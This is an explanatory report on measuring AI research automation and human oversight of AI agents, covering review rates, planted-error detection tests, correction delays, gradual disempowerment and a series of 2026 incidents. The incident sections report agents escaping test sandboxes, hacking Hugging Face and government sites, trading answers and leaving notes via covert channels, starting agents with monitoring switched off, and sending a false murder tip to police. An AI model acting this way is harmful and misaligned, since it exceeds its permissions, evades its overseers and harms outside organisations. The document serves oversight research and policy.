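Kwa's simplest model treats research output as a product of code and everything else researchers do, such as planning experiments. If coding took a share β of researchers' time before AI, and they now produce M times as much code with no change in the rest, their research output grows by a factor of M^β. If β is one half and M is 8, the factor is √8, or about 2.8.

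This result hardly depends on how well code can substitute for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would have moved many hours from coding to other work as AI made coding faster. Producing eight times as much code would then have required a very large speedup per hour, perhaps 23-fold. If code is a good substitute, they would have spent more time on it, so the speedup per hour must have been smaller, perhaps fivefold. Across this range, the estimated gain stays between 2.75 and 2.91.

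The weaker point is the quality of the code. An earlier METR experiment suggests that developers who use AI write perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for similar work, though that estimate is very uncertain. Kwa corrects for this, and for AI speeding up low-stakes code the most, and gets a gain of 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers may also be producing tools and charts they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, but others at METR disagree with the analysis.

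The pace of research depends on computing power as well as researchers' output. Using a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, Kwa calculates that a 2.83-fold gain in researchers' output makes research 1.77 times as fast. A policymaker would be badly wrong to take eight times as much code to mean eight times as much progress, though the figure is probably still meaningful.

Employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them may be wrong. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much. The company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. In METR's experiment, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by about 20%, though inexperience with the tools explains part of that error.

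Companies could make code figures more informative by defining what they count, checking samples for padding and usefulness, and reporting how researchers divide their time. This would take staff time but reveal few secrets. Redwood Research thinks the share of merged code may be worth tracking even without this work, because it has some predictive value and is easier to measure than the overall speedup. But even corrected for quality, the share would not measure oversight, since code can be excellent without any person having read it.

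Ratios of agent time to human time have no upper limit, but a single large project can distort them. Pistillo and colleagues mention the mathematics project in which OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. If all the agents ran throughout, they worked about 110,000 eight-hour days. In a research organization with 1,000 people and a 60-workday quarter, this project would add about 1.8 agent workdays per human workday to the quarterly ratio, even if nobody else had changed how they work. Publishing the ratio with and without the largest projects would mostly fix this.

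### Figures that nobody can add together

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the hours of interactive AI agents at the company outnumbered employees' hours by six to one. OpenAI's ratio is similar, at 5.7 agent workdays per human workday, but it covers the company's research organization, while Anthropic's covers interactive agents and employees in general. Idle time may matter even more. If the six hours were 80% idle, the rate Anthropic reports for Claude sessions, the agents worked only about 1.2 hours for each hour that employees worked.

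A further problem is that "agent" has no widely accepted definition, according to *Defining AI Agents*, a September 2026 survey by Lassiter and Bent. They quote OpenAI's definition, systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and one from Anthropic, systems where models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The tool test in Anthropic's February study is a third.

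A program might renew parking permits by always following the same steps, with an AI model reading the form, filling it in and paying. It has tools and completes a task for someone, so it would count as an agent under Anthropic's February definition and probably under OpenAI's. It would not count under the definition that Lassiter and Bent quote from Anthropic, because the model does not choose the steps. If a city ran a million of these renewals a year, the choice of definition could noticeably change a national total.

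Lassiter and Bent propose comparing systems on five dimensions: interaction with the environment, learning, autonomy, pursuit of goals, and consistency over time. They have also compiled a public collection of tests for each. This should help researchers say what they tested, but many of the tests measure skill, which is of limited use for counting unsupervised activity. For example, the Tool Dexterity Index gives an agent 1 point for using the best tool, −1 for misusing a tool and −0.5 for overlooking a better one, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. An agent that chooses well six times out of ten, misuses a tool twice and overlooks a better one twice scores 0.3, whether or not a person approved each choice.

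Another approach is to rate the settings in an agent's software, which makes the label less important. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, tried this on ten applications that developers had built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. Three researchers read the code without running it and rated five features as lower, middle or higher in autonomy. Two features concern impact, namely what actions the agent can take and how far its environment confines it. The other three concern oversight:

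- whether the interaction between agents follows a fixed course or can continue without limit
- whether the agent consults a person
- whether anyone can see what it is doing

Some ratings depend largely on one setting. For example, AutoGen lets developers choose whether an agent asks for human input at every step, only about when to stop, or never. Seven of the ten applications received the highest autonomy rating for human input. Eight received the highest rating for actions, generally because they could run arbitrary code.

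The raters agreed fairly well on whether an agent consults a person, with an agreement score of 0.65 after allowing for chance. Their agreement on what actions an agent can take was only 0.30, partly because developers can add their own tools outside the framework. Agreement on Stein's three classes of tool, measured later, was 0.7. The categories differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that sorting single tools is more reliable than judging a whole application.

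Code inspection takes few resources and avoids the danger of running a risky agent. It also showed that developers mostly kept AutoGen's default settings, though one application, Composio, consistently overrode the default that keeps code inside a protected container. A regulator could therefore learn a good deal by tracking the defaults of a few popular frameworks, but it would need access to private code to inspect commercial agents.

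The ratings also describe what an agent may do, not how people use it. An application with one user counts as much as one with a million unless someone adds usage data. An agent that consults its user may also run other agents that never do. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click. They think the answer may depend on what kinds of action require approval, so even a good autonomy rating would need a breakdown by the consequences of the agent's actions.

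A shared task list could give companies the same categories for reporting on AI research. Epoch AI built its own list because O\*NET's was too vague. O\*NET's first task for computer and information research scientists is to analyze problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which covers almost everything they do. Epoch AI's list includes tasks as specific as watching a training run and catching problems as they arise. It splits a task when AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times, so rapid change in one part is less likely to be hidden by an average.

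Figures based on the same list are not necessarily comparable. OpenAI reports agents' success rates using Epoch AI's task categories, while Anthropic reports automation levels using its scale, and only as company-wide shares. An agent might succeed at 80% of tasks in a category that people still lead, or lead a category in which it often fails. Companies would have to agree on both the tasks and what to measure for each. They would also have to pay for regular updates, because AI may come to do research in ways increasingly unlike human work. For example, it may not need to write memos to other AI systems.

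The current list includes decisions such as which experiment to run next and whether to commit a large amount of computing power to a project. Pistillo and colleagues point out that it omits safety-critical decisions, such as whether to relax the monitoring of agents. Unless a regulator adds them, a company could hand one of these decisions to an agent without changing any figure it reports.

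## Reading the figures for signs that human oversight is weakening

Even detailed figures on agent activity don't show whether people could still notice and stop a serious mistake. A company can lose that ability over months without anyone deciding to give it up. The review rate is the easiest figure to report, but it is a poor guide to whether this is happening. It would be much more informative to test how many planted errors people and monitors catch and to time how long corrections take.

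### How oversight erodes without a decision

The simplest cause of weaker oversight is the volume of work that agents produce. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half their work week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Staff have responded by building tools that show them what agents are doing, which may preserve a good deal of oversight. But someone who can't read everything must approve some work without reading it properly, or let another AI system check it. Pistillo and colleagues expect the volume of work to push companies toward both. They quote a February 2026 document in which Anthropic acknowledged that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

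When AI systems check agents' activity, people mainly see what those systems pass on. At Anthropic, one system flags suspicious activity, and others filter and summarize the flags before a person reads any of them. If the monitor resembles the agent it watches, it may have the same weaknesses and miss the errors the agent is most likely to make.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that researchers who do less hands-on work could also lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, that an agent that nearly always works is harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people grow complacent.

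Automation can also strengthen oversight. Chan and colleagues point out that agents leave detailed logs, that companies can watch them continuously, which human staff would not accept, and that researchers who hand over routine work have more time for checking. They therefore propose tracking the oversight gap, which is the oversight the work needs minus the oversight it gets. Suppose a travel company's agents make 100 bookings a day that need a careful check, and staff check 90 of them. A year later, 300 bookings a day need a check and staff check 150. Staff are checking two-thirds more bookings, but the gap has grown from 10 to 150.

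### The same argument for society as a whole

Gradual disempowerment is the idea that people could lose control of society through many small, individually reasonable handovers to AI, without a sudden takeover. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) express this idea mathematically in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the research organization RAND. Their model tracks decisive coalitions, which are groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would leave it unable to settle the decision.

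If a panel of five people decides appeals over welfare benefits by majority vote, any three members can settle an appeal. There are ten such groups of three, all of them human. If AI systems replace two members, only one of the ten groups is still all human, though each still includes at least one person. Replacing a third member adds just one more AI system, as the second replacement did, but the three AI systems can then settle an appeal by themselves and the two remaining people cannot.

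In the model, people can drop out of decisions or AI systems can gain a say in them, and either can lead to this point. The model also includes agenda control, in which AI shapes the options that people see. An AI system could choose which remedies to put before the panel while all five people kept their seats, and a statistic on who votes would show no change.

In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks AI has authority over. The override rate, like the number of interventions per session, is hard to interpret alone. Boudreaux argues that a loss of control could become permanent because AI systems would have to agree to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from many institutions would be costly.

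The model describes an end state but is not evidence that any country is approaching one. Organizations can reverse a handover that goes badly, and whether small losses add up depends partly on how often organizations reverse them. A statistical office that counted handovers would therefore need to count reversals too. RAND is still developing what it calls agency audits, which would assess how a new AI model might affect human decision-making.

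### One review in a million

Inside AI companies there are already enough figures for a rough estimate of the review rate. Pistillo and colleagues calculated one for Anthropic from the company's own reports:

1. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week. (A transcript is a record of an agent's work.)
2. They flag one to two transcripts in every thousand. Dividing 100,000 by 0.002 gives a total of 50 million transcripts a week, and dividing by 0.001 gives 100 million.
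3. People review about 50 transcripts a week. That is 0.0001% of 50 million, or 0.00005% of 100 million.

Safety reviewers therefore read between one in a million and one in two million transcripts, and about one in 2,000 of those the monitors flag. The estimate is only for Anthropic's most-used internal platform. It also combines figures from two documents, a risk report from August 2026 and Anthropic's September measurements, which may not cover exactly the same weeks.

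Pistillo and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's monitors passed on between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding sessions for review. Taking both companies together, they say that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity. That figure covers only dedicated safety review and does not count engineers who watch an agent work or read its code before using it. People probably look at a much larger share of agent activity, but the companies' figures do not show how much larger.

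A very low review rate need not mean weak oversight. Suppose agents sabotage research in 20 of 50 million transcripts. If the monitors flag all 20 and rank them among the 50 most suspicious, reviewers will see every case while reading only one transcript in a million. If the monitors miss all 20, reading more of the flagged transcripts won't help, and even 5,000 transcripts chosen at random would have only about a 1 in 500 chance of including any of them.

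Automated searches can cover far more transcripts than people can read. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the search identified four cybersecurity evaluations in which the company's models had reached the open internet. A reviewer reading one transcript a minute without a break would need more than 900 years to read all 481 million. However, the number of transcripts searched doesn't show how many cases the search missed.

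A high review rate can be just as misleading. A reviewer who clears 1,200 actions in an eight-hour day has 24 seconds for each, and the company can truthfully report that it reviewed 100% of them. If the agents double their output and the company asks the same reviewer to keep up, the time falls to 12 seconds and the review rate stays at 100%. Reporting the average time per review would reveal this and take little effort. The average still wouldn't show whether 24 seconds was enough, which depends on whether the reviewer is checking a train time or a medical dose.

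### People who approve but do not decide

Passi and Singh show how much reading a proper review can involve. They describe a study in which five cooperating agents answered a question about which two US presidents were born farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log was 7,230 words long. At 240 words a minute, reading it would take about half an hour, and a reviewer with 24 seconds could read fewer than 100 words.

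Checking only an agent's answer is faster than checking its steps, but it can miss mistakes in how the agent reached the answer. At a computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated averages for each fly and then combined them, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly was close to average, so the result fell within the permitted range and would have passed a check of the output. The researchers found the mistake only when they went through the agent's steps.

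Passi and Singh conclude that people can oversee an agent effectively only if they know what it can and cannot do, see what it is doing, have real control over it, and can step in before a failure does damage. They found that the makers of the agents they observed tend to provide ways to step in, and sometimes control, but give less attention to helping people know what the agent can do and see what it is doing. A pause button is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. This research shows how a formal check can fail, but fieldwork in one laboratory can't show how often checks fail elsewhere.

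A randomized trial gives stronger evidence about one kind of failure. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the common assumption that agents do the work while experts make the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* by asking 50 professional analysts to work with Claude Code on a realistic problem. The problem, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), was whether a fictional farming cooperative should offer an advisory service to all its farms or end it. The cooperative's board wanted the service to raise productivity by about 3% to 4%.

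The analysts faced four choices, such as how to measure productivity. Each choice had two defensible options, and the analysts didn't know that a coin flip determined which one the agent would favor. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. Even analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

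The agent also favored one final recommendation, chosen at random, but the effect was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and could have been chance. However, the agent's preferences on the four earlier choices alone correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory and needs confirmation. If it holds up, a company that keeps only the final decision for a person may leave much of the agent's influence in place.

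More than half of the analysts considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. Professional experience may offer little protection against this. An article in The Transmitter describes an experiment in which manipulated listing prices influenced real estate agents as much as students, but the students admitted it and the professionals largely denied it. If experts said in a survey that they had made their own decisions, their answers would therefore be weak evidence that they had.

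Following the agent was not a mistake in this trial, because both options were reasonable. Relying on the agent in general may even have been sensible. 凤凰网 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The danger is greater when many teams use the same model, because if it always favors the same option, their agreement will look like independent confirmation. The researchers suggest that agents should present the best case for both sides, or ask for the user's view before giving their own.

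Agent activity statistics would probably miss this kind of influence. On the automation-level scale, the analysts' work might well count as AL3, where people make the decisions. A company could estimate the influence directly by repeating the coin flip on a small sample of real, low-stakes choices between good options. If approvals matched the coin flips, people would be approving the choices without really making them.

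### Planting errors to measure detection

The detection rate is a more direct measure of oversight than the review rate. Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies plant flaws throughout their agents' activity, such as a code change containing a hidden way into a system, and measure how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. US regulators already require similar tests in other fields. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds. Clinical laboratories must process test samples alongside real patients' samples, without being told the correct results, or face penalties.

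Testing the whole process matters because losses accumulate across steps. Suppose a company plants 1,000 errors. Its monitors cover 90% of activity, including 900 of the errors, and flag 80% of those, or 720. Automated filters pass half of the flags to people, who recognize three-quarters of the 360 errors they see, or 270. Each step keeps at least half of the errors that reach it, but the company catches only 27% of the total. Improving the filters would help most. If they passed on every flag and reviewers stayed as accurate as before, the detection rate would rise to 54%, compared with 36% if reviewers instead recognized every error they saw.

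The number of missed errors depends heavily on the definition of "caught". Pistillo and colleagues count a flaw as missed if neither the monitors nor people identify it. By that definition, the company in the example missed only 280 errors, because its monitors flagged the other 720. People correctly identified only 270. At Anthropic, where people read about one flag in 2,000, counting every error that monitors flag could give a very different result from counting only those that people identify. A reporting standard should count an error as caught only when a person or an automated system has stopped or corrected it.

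AI companies have begun to test their monitors. Apollo Research planted failures of varying severity in real records of agent activity to see what the monitors for Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents missed. According to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers. Anthropic says it did not extensively evaluate its summarization and human review steps, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. Apollo runs such tests and so has some interest in demand for them, but both companies acknowledge the gap it describes.

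Monitoring coverage is also incomplete. OpenAI says it monitors its leading models in most settings, and its agents have sometimes started other agents with monitoring switched off. A test that planted errors only where monitors were running would miss these gaps, so Pistillo and colleagues want errors planted across all activity.

Several problems limit what the detection rate can show:

- **Suspicion.** Both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test, so the detection rate in tests is probably higher than in normal work.
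- **Unfamiliar errors.** Testers can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of.
- **False alarms.** A reviewer who rejects everything catches every planted error, so companies should also report how much good work reviewers reject.
- **Chance.** With 100 planted errors per quarter, luck alone could easily move the result by five percentage points. To detect a real fall from 90% to 85% reliably, a company would need roughly 700 errors in each period.

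The company must also remove every planted error before it does harm. Chan and colleagues propose the safer alternative of telling an AI system to sabotage research inside a closed copy of the company's systems. This can't damage real work, but it is less realistic and more likely to look like a test. Both approaches show only whether people and monitors would notice sabotage, not how often agents would attempt it without instructions.

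### Timing the correction

Even after an error has been caught, it can do damage until someone corrects it. Pistillo and colleagues divide the time before correction into three parts: from the action to the flag, from the flag to the start of human review, and from review to correction. Their example is an OpenAI agent that reached an outside chatbot through the system computers use to look up internet addresses. A monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that.

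A company that reported only the time until a person responded would have reported 18 minutes and left out nearly 90% of the delay, which came afterward. Anthropic says that its reviews almost always take place within a week of the activity, and within a few days when a model is newly in use. These figures leave out the time to correct whatever reviewers find.

Pistillo and colleagues also want governments to treat a sudden increase in these times as an alarm. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people could review 50 a week, clearing them would take 100 weeks, and the agents might keep producing more. The backlog could clear sooner if the company reassigned staff in an emergency, or if stopping one faulty process resolved thousands of flags at once. More importantly, Anthropic's reviewers already face 100,000 flags a week and never try to read them all. The calculation therefore applies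 best to flags that still need a person after automated filtering. A reporting standard would have to count these separately, because a backlog that included every flag would look unmanageable even in a normal week.

A slowly growing backlog is harder to notice than a sudden surge. If 60 flags a week need a person and reviewers can handle 50, the backlog grows by ten each week. After a year it reaches 520, and a new flag waits more than ten weeks. Reviewers still handle about 83 flags for every 100 that arrive, which may not look alarming. The average review time can also understate the delay if it includes only completed reviews, because it leaves out the flags that are still waiting. Companies should therefore also report how many flags are waiting and how old they are. Governments might still receive these figures too late to act.

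Delays may also encourage companies to let AI systems stop suspicious processes or withdraw an agent's access without waiting for a person. This would often be safer, but it would shorten response times while reducing human involvement. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report separately how many flags AI systems resolve alone and how long that takes.

### Metrics for AI research

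Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for AI companies. Five mainly track how far and how fast AI is automating research. They cover how well AI does on research tasks, how it compares on those tasks with people and with teams of people and AI, how much less computing power the same performance requires each year, how companies divide their computing power, and how much of their research spending goes to computing power. The other nine relate more directly to oversight.

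| What a company would record | Possible warning sign | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage attempts caught in controlled tests | People and monitors catch a smaller share | Test conditions may be unrealistic |
| Harmful behavior in evaluations, such as cheating or sabotage | More of it, so agents need more oversight | Models may recognize the test and behave better |
| Staff views on how much AI helps with each task | AI speeds up research more than checking | People misjudge their own productivity |
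| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Staff adopt its recommendations with little change | Staff may play down AI's part |
| How researchers spend their time | Less time on review as output grows | Tracking raises privacy concerns and doesn't measure attention |
| Defects in AI-produced work, by type of review | More defects, or later discovery | Companies define defects and review differently |
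| AI attempts to subvert real research | More attempts, or more serious ones | Agents may hide them |
| Number and seniority of researchers | Fewer people available to check | Headcount also changes for other reasons |
| Actions AI may take at each level of approval | More serious actions need no approval | Permissions don't show actual use |

Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. They would be particularly concerned if AI took a larger part in high-stakes decisions while defects in its work also increased. A rise in recorded subversion attempts is harder to interpret, because better monitors would also find more of them.

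Tracking defects comes closest to measuring oversight in real work. A company would take a random sample of code changes or analyses and record what kind of review each received, what defects were found, and when. If reviewed work had as many serious defects as unreviewed work, the review might be adding nothing. But reviewers might be getting the hardest work, so the company would need to compare work of similar difficulty. Chan and colleagues think this metric takes the most effort of the oversight metrics they recommend to companies.

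They suggest that companies begin with AI's part in high-stakes decisions, researchers' time and the list of permissions. For confidential reporting to governments, they suggest high-stakes decisions, subversion attempts, computing use and computing's share of spending. From those figures, a government would learn more about how much oversight research needs than about how well people provide it. A government mainly concerned that oversight is weakening should probably also ask for defects and detection rates, even though they are more expensive to collect.

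Pistillo and colleagues propose that the figures also cover decisions that companies promise to reserve for people, such as approving a large training run. Companies would report any case in which an agent made such a decision anyway. They would also plant flawed proposals among those that agents submit for approval, and record how often people reject them. This test would help show whether people are making decisions or just approving whatever agents submit. Companies would first have to publish the list of reserved decisions, but Anthropic has said only that it is considering human approval for "certain decisions".

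### Banks, hospitals and public agencies

Some of these measures would work well outside AI companies. A bank could plant fictitious payments with signs of fraud among those its agents process. A benefits agency could include invented claims with a known error. Both could record how long staff took to notice and correct the problem. They would need a way to insert test cases safely and withdraw them in time, but not transcripts of everything the agents did. Clinical laboratories already take part in such tests, so hospitals could draw on their experience.

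Small organizations would have trouble getting precise results. A clinic whose agents handle 200 referrals a week could not plant 700 errors a quarter without disrupting its work, since that would be more than one test case for every four real ones. A regulator could get a useful national figure by combining results from many clinics that used the same test cases, but it would learn little about any one clinic from that figure.

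Limited access to records is another obstacle. An AI company can monitor its own agents from beginning to end, but a hospital that buys an agent depends on the supplier for much of that information. Passi and Singh recommend that before organizations adopt an agent, they require access to the records of any incident and the right to an independent assessment. They also recommend deciding in advance who can stop an agent, withdraw its access or order it to repeat its work. A regulator could check these arrangements without collecting any statistics.

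Measures designed around AI research transfer less well to other fields. The number of AI researchers and the division of computing power are of little use in a hospital, and the automation-level scale would need a new list of tasks for each profession. Deliberate sabotage by agents matters less to a benefits agency than ordinary errors repeated across thousands of claims. A list of what agents may do without approval should transfer easily, because an organization needs only to know its own rules to write one.

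In hospitals, a single detection rate may not be enough to show whether human oversight is weakening. In a study described by The Transmitter, 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer assistance. The six most skilled found significantly fewer of the difficult cancers with it. Six readers are too few to support a general rule, but an average across all 50 could hide such a loss. A hospital should test its staff both with and without the AI system and report its best readers' results separately.

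Testing staff without AI would also show whether they are losing practice. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organizations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require keeping the expertise to do so. A benefits agency could have staff decide a sample of old claims without AI once a year, and compare their accuracy and speed with the year before. The agency would have to pay for the staff time, but if accuracy fell every year, it would know that it was losing its ability to take the work back, even if its agents were still performing well.

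## Checking whether the figures arrive in time

The objection that figures on agents arrive too late is strong for decisions people must make within hours or days, such as whether to stop a test, but much weaker for decisions that take a year or more, such as hiring inspectors.

### How old the figures would be

The reporting lag has three parts. Collection is the wait for a period such as a quarter to end and for companies to send in their records. Processing is the time spent classifying the activity and checking the result. Publication is the wait between a finished figure and its release, often for legal or security review. A further delay, response, follows the release, while people work out what the figure means and what to do about it.

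Suppose a government publishes a quarterly average two months after the quarter ends. The activity it covers took place, on average, 1.5 months before the end of the quarter, so the figure is 3.5 months old at release. It remains the latest figure until the next release three months later, when it is 6.5 months old.

Nobody has measured how fast agent activity as a whole is growing. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. If agent activity grew that fast, the true level would be about twice the published figure at release (2^(3.5/3.6) ≈ 1.96) and about 3.5 times that figure just before the next release (2^(6.5/3.6) ≈ 3.50). Activity may well grow at a different rate, because agents that can do longer tasks don't necessarily do more of them.

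| Schedule | Age at release | Age when replaced | True level divided by published level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly, two months after the quarter | 3.5 months | 6.5 months | 2.0, rising to 3.5 |
| Quarterly, two weeks after the quarter | 2 months | 5 months | 1.5, rising to 2.6 |
| Monthly, two months after the month | 2.5 months | 3.5 months | 1.6, rising to 2.0 |
| Monthly, two weeks after the month | 1 month | 2 months | 1.2, rising to 1.5 |

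Switching from quarterly to monthly figures reduces the worst error more than faster processing does. It also triples the number of reports that companies have to prepare.

The share of research that AI leads at Anthropic rose between February and August 2026. If the rise was steady, the share grew by about four percentage points a month, and a figure 3.5 months old would have been about 15 points too low in August.

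A known lag matters less when growth is steady, because readers can project the figure forward. These projections go wrong when the rate changes. If activity had been doubling every 7.2 months and then sped up to doubling every 3.6 months, projecting a 3.5-month-old figure at the old rate would give an estimate about 30% too low. With a 6.5-month-old figure, the estimate would be too low by nearly half.

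### The incidents of 2026

During 2026, agents from several companies reached outside websites and computer systems without permission. The most serious case happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions. While looking for answers to the test, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

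OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes a timeline. On May 12, an agent left a note for other agents in an internal service that stored software packages. Two weeks later, an agent used the same service to reach the internet. One OpenAI team noticed both kinds of activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not know that the agents had built a message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity on June 27 and that they decided the test could continue. On July 10, an agent found and shared working credentials for Hugging Face accounts. A day later, agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers.

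Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised its own alert on July 19, and the company connected the two the next day. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Faster statistics would probably not have changed this sequence. OpenAI had a relevant observation six weeks before the breach and a direct alert two weeks before it, so the harmful delay was in the response.

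Outsiders made several other cases public. On September 4, four researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had used public wikis to trade answers during a web research test (Willison, *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, 2026). OpenAI had known for weeks and not disclosed it, according to Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026). Volunteers started looking for more cases and within a week had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

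Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behavior of AI systems, searched the public records of urlquery.net, a service that scans web addresses for security threats. AI agents had been using the service to get around limits on their internet access. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) traces this activity back to March 6, with weaker evidence from November 2025. In the March case, an agent was looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics. When a direct request failed, it tried a service that turns web pages into text, and then packed a small program into a web address. In May and June, agents whose tasks had nothing to do with hacking tried to hack three public data providers, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, apparently without success.

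A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) described similar attempts found in a Portuguese web archive. On June 17, agents used the archive to send more than 200,000 requests to a US Education Department website, including a crude and unsuccessful hacking attempt. Over 10,000 requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", and nearly all of those matched a single question from a public test of web research. *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that on September 25 OpenAI disclosed its agents' activity on US government sites. Transluce informed the Education Department the same day.

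Public records often show what agents did but not whose agents they were. Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute the attempts on Canada's national archive to OpenAI. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists other cases where both the model and its operator are unknown. It also includes attempts by MiniMax, GLM and Grok models to get around website restrictions, so the problem is not limited to OpenAI and Anthropic.

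Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of the company's own records of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude had gained access to the systems of three real organizations in total. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the access.

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked the model to invent and perform tasks on randomly selected web pages. The notification went to the police's spam folder, and Anthropic found the tip in its logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police criticized the company for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times'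 *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

Rocha reported in *Agente da OpenAI volta a infiltrar-se num site do governo australiano* (2026) that agents had reached a second Australian government website in June. The authorities did not learn of it until around October 2, an even longer delay.

| Incident | First known activity | Who brought it to light | First public disclosure | Time between |
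|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of urlquery.net | March 6 | Transluce | September 23 | 201 days |
| Break-ins during Anthropic's tests | April | Anthropic, in a review that began on July 23 | July 30 | 3 to 4 months |
| Messages on public wikis | May 24 | Outside researchers | September 4 | 103 days |
| Canada's national archive | May 28 | Transluce | September 30 | 125 days |
| US Education Department | June 17 | OpenAI and Transluce | September 25 | 100 days |
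| Australian health institute | June 20 | Transluce, on the day Australia's prime minister announced intrusions into government sites | September 23 | 95 days |
| Second Australian government site | June | OpenAI | About October 2 | 3 to 4 months |
| Hugging Face | July 10 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI on July 21 | July 16 | 6 days |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | July 18 | Anthropic, from its logs | October 9 | 83 days |

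The only alert from live monitoring that clearly led to a disclosure was OpenAI's on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had made its own disclosure. The list leaves out any attempts that monitors stopped immediately, since those rarely make the news, so it can't show how often monitoring works.

### Whether any published figure moved first

Several public statistics had risen before these incidents. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* describes an estimate by the security firm Human Security that AI-driven web traffic nearly tripled in 2025. Anthropic had reported in February that the longest Claude Code turns were getting longer. Neither increase was a sign of agents escaping from tests. In Human Security's data, 77% of agents' traffic went to product search pages. Anthropic's figures on AI-led research covered the right months, but the company did not publish them until September.

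The most relevant series was in OpenAI's own records. The company's review found that agents increasingly probed hidden files and network settings, and increasingly sent each other unauthorized messages, during a training run that contributed to the main model in the breach. OpenAI calculated the rates of both behaviors only after the breach, using monitors that it had improved with hindsight. The monitors it had in May might not have shown the increases. Nobody outside the company knows how often similar increases occur without an incident following.

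Transluce's daily counts are another candidate. The records include thousands of agent requests from mid-April, nearly three months before the Hugging Face breach, and anyone could have looked them up. But Cable and colleagues linked this activity to OpenAI's agents partly because its targets and timing matched the messages on the wikis, and there were no such messages in April.

Expert assessments came closer to giving timely warning than any published series. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) examined agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission. The report appeared on May 19, about two and a half months after the middle of the period it covered. That was seven weeks before the Hugging Face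 breach, but a week after the first note on OpenAI's message board. The report warned of the right kind of problem but did not predict where or when it would occur. In August, according to DiMolfetta, former US officials also warned that agents might intrude on government systems. The public did not know that agents had already tried to do so.

### How to test an early-warning indicator

An early-warning indicator has to move early enough before an event for someone to act. It should also miss few events and raise few false alarms. Economists who study financial crises have tested indicators in this way for decades. They choose a threshold for the indicator and a warning window, such as the two years before each crisis. If the indicator crosses the threshold in a month within the window, that month counts as a correct signal. Any other month in which it crosses the threshold counts as a false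 alarm.

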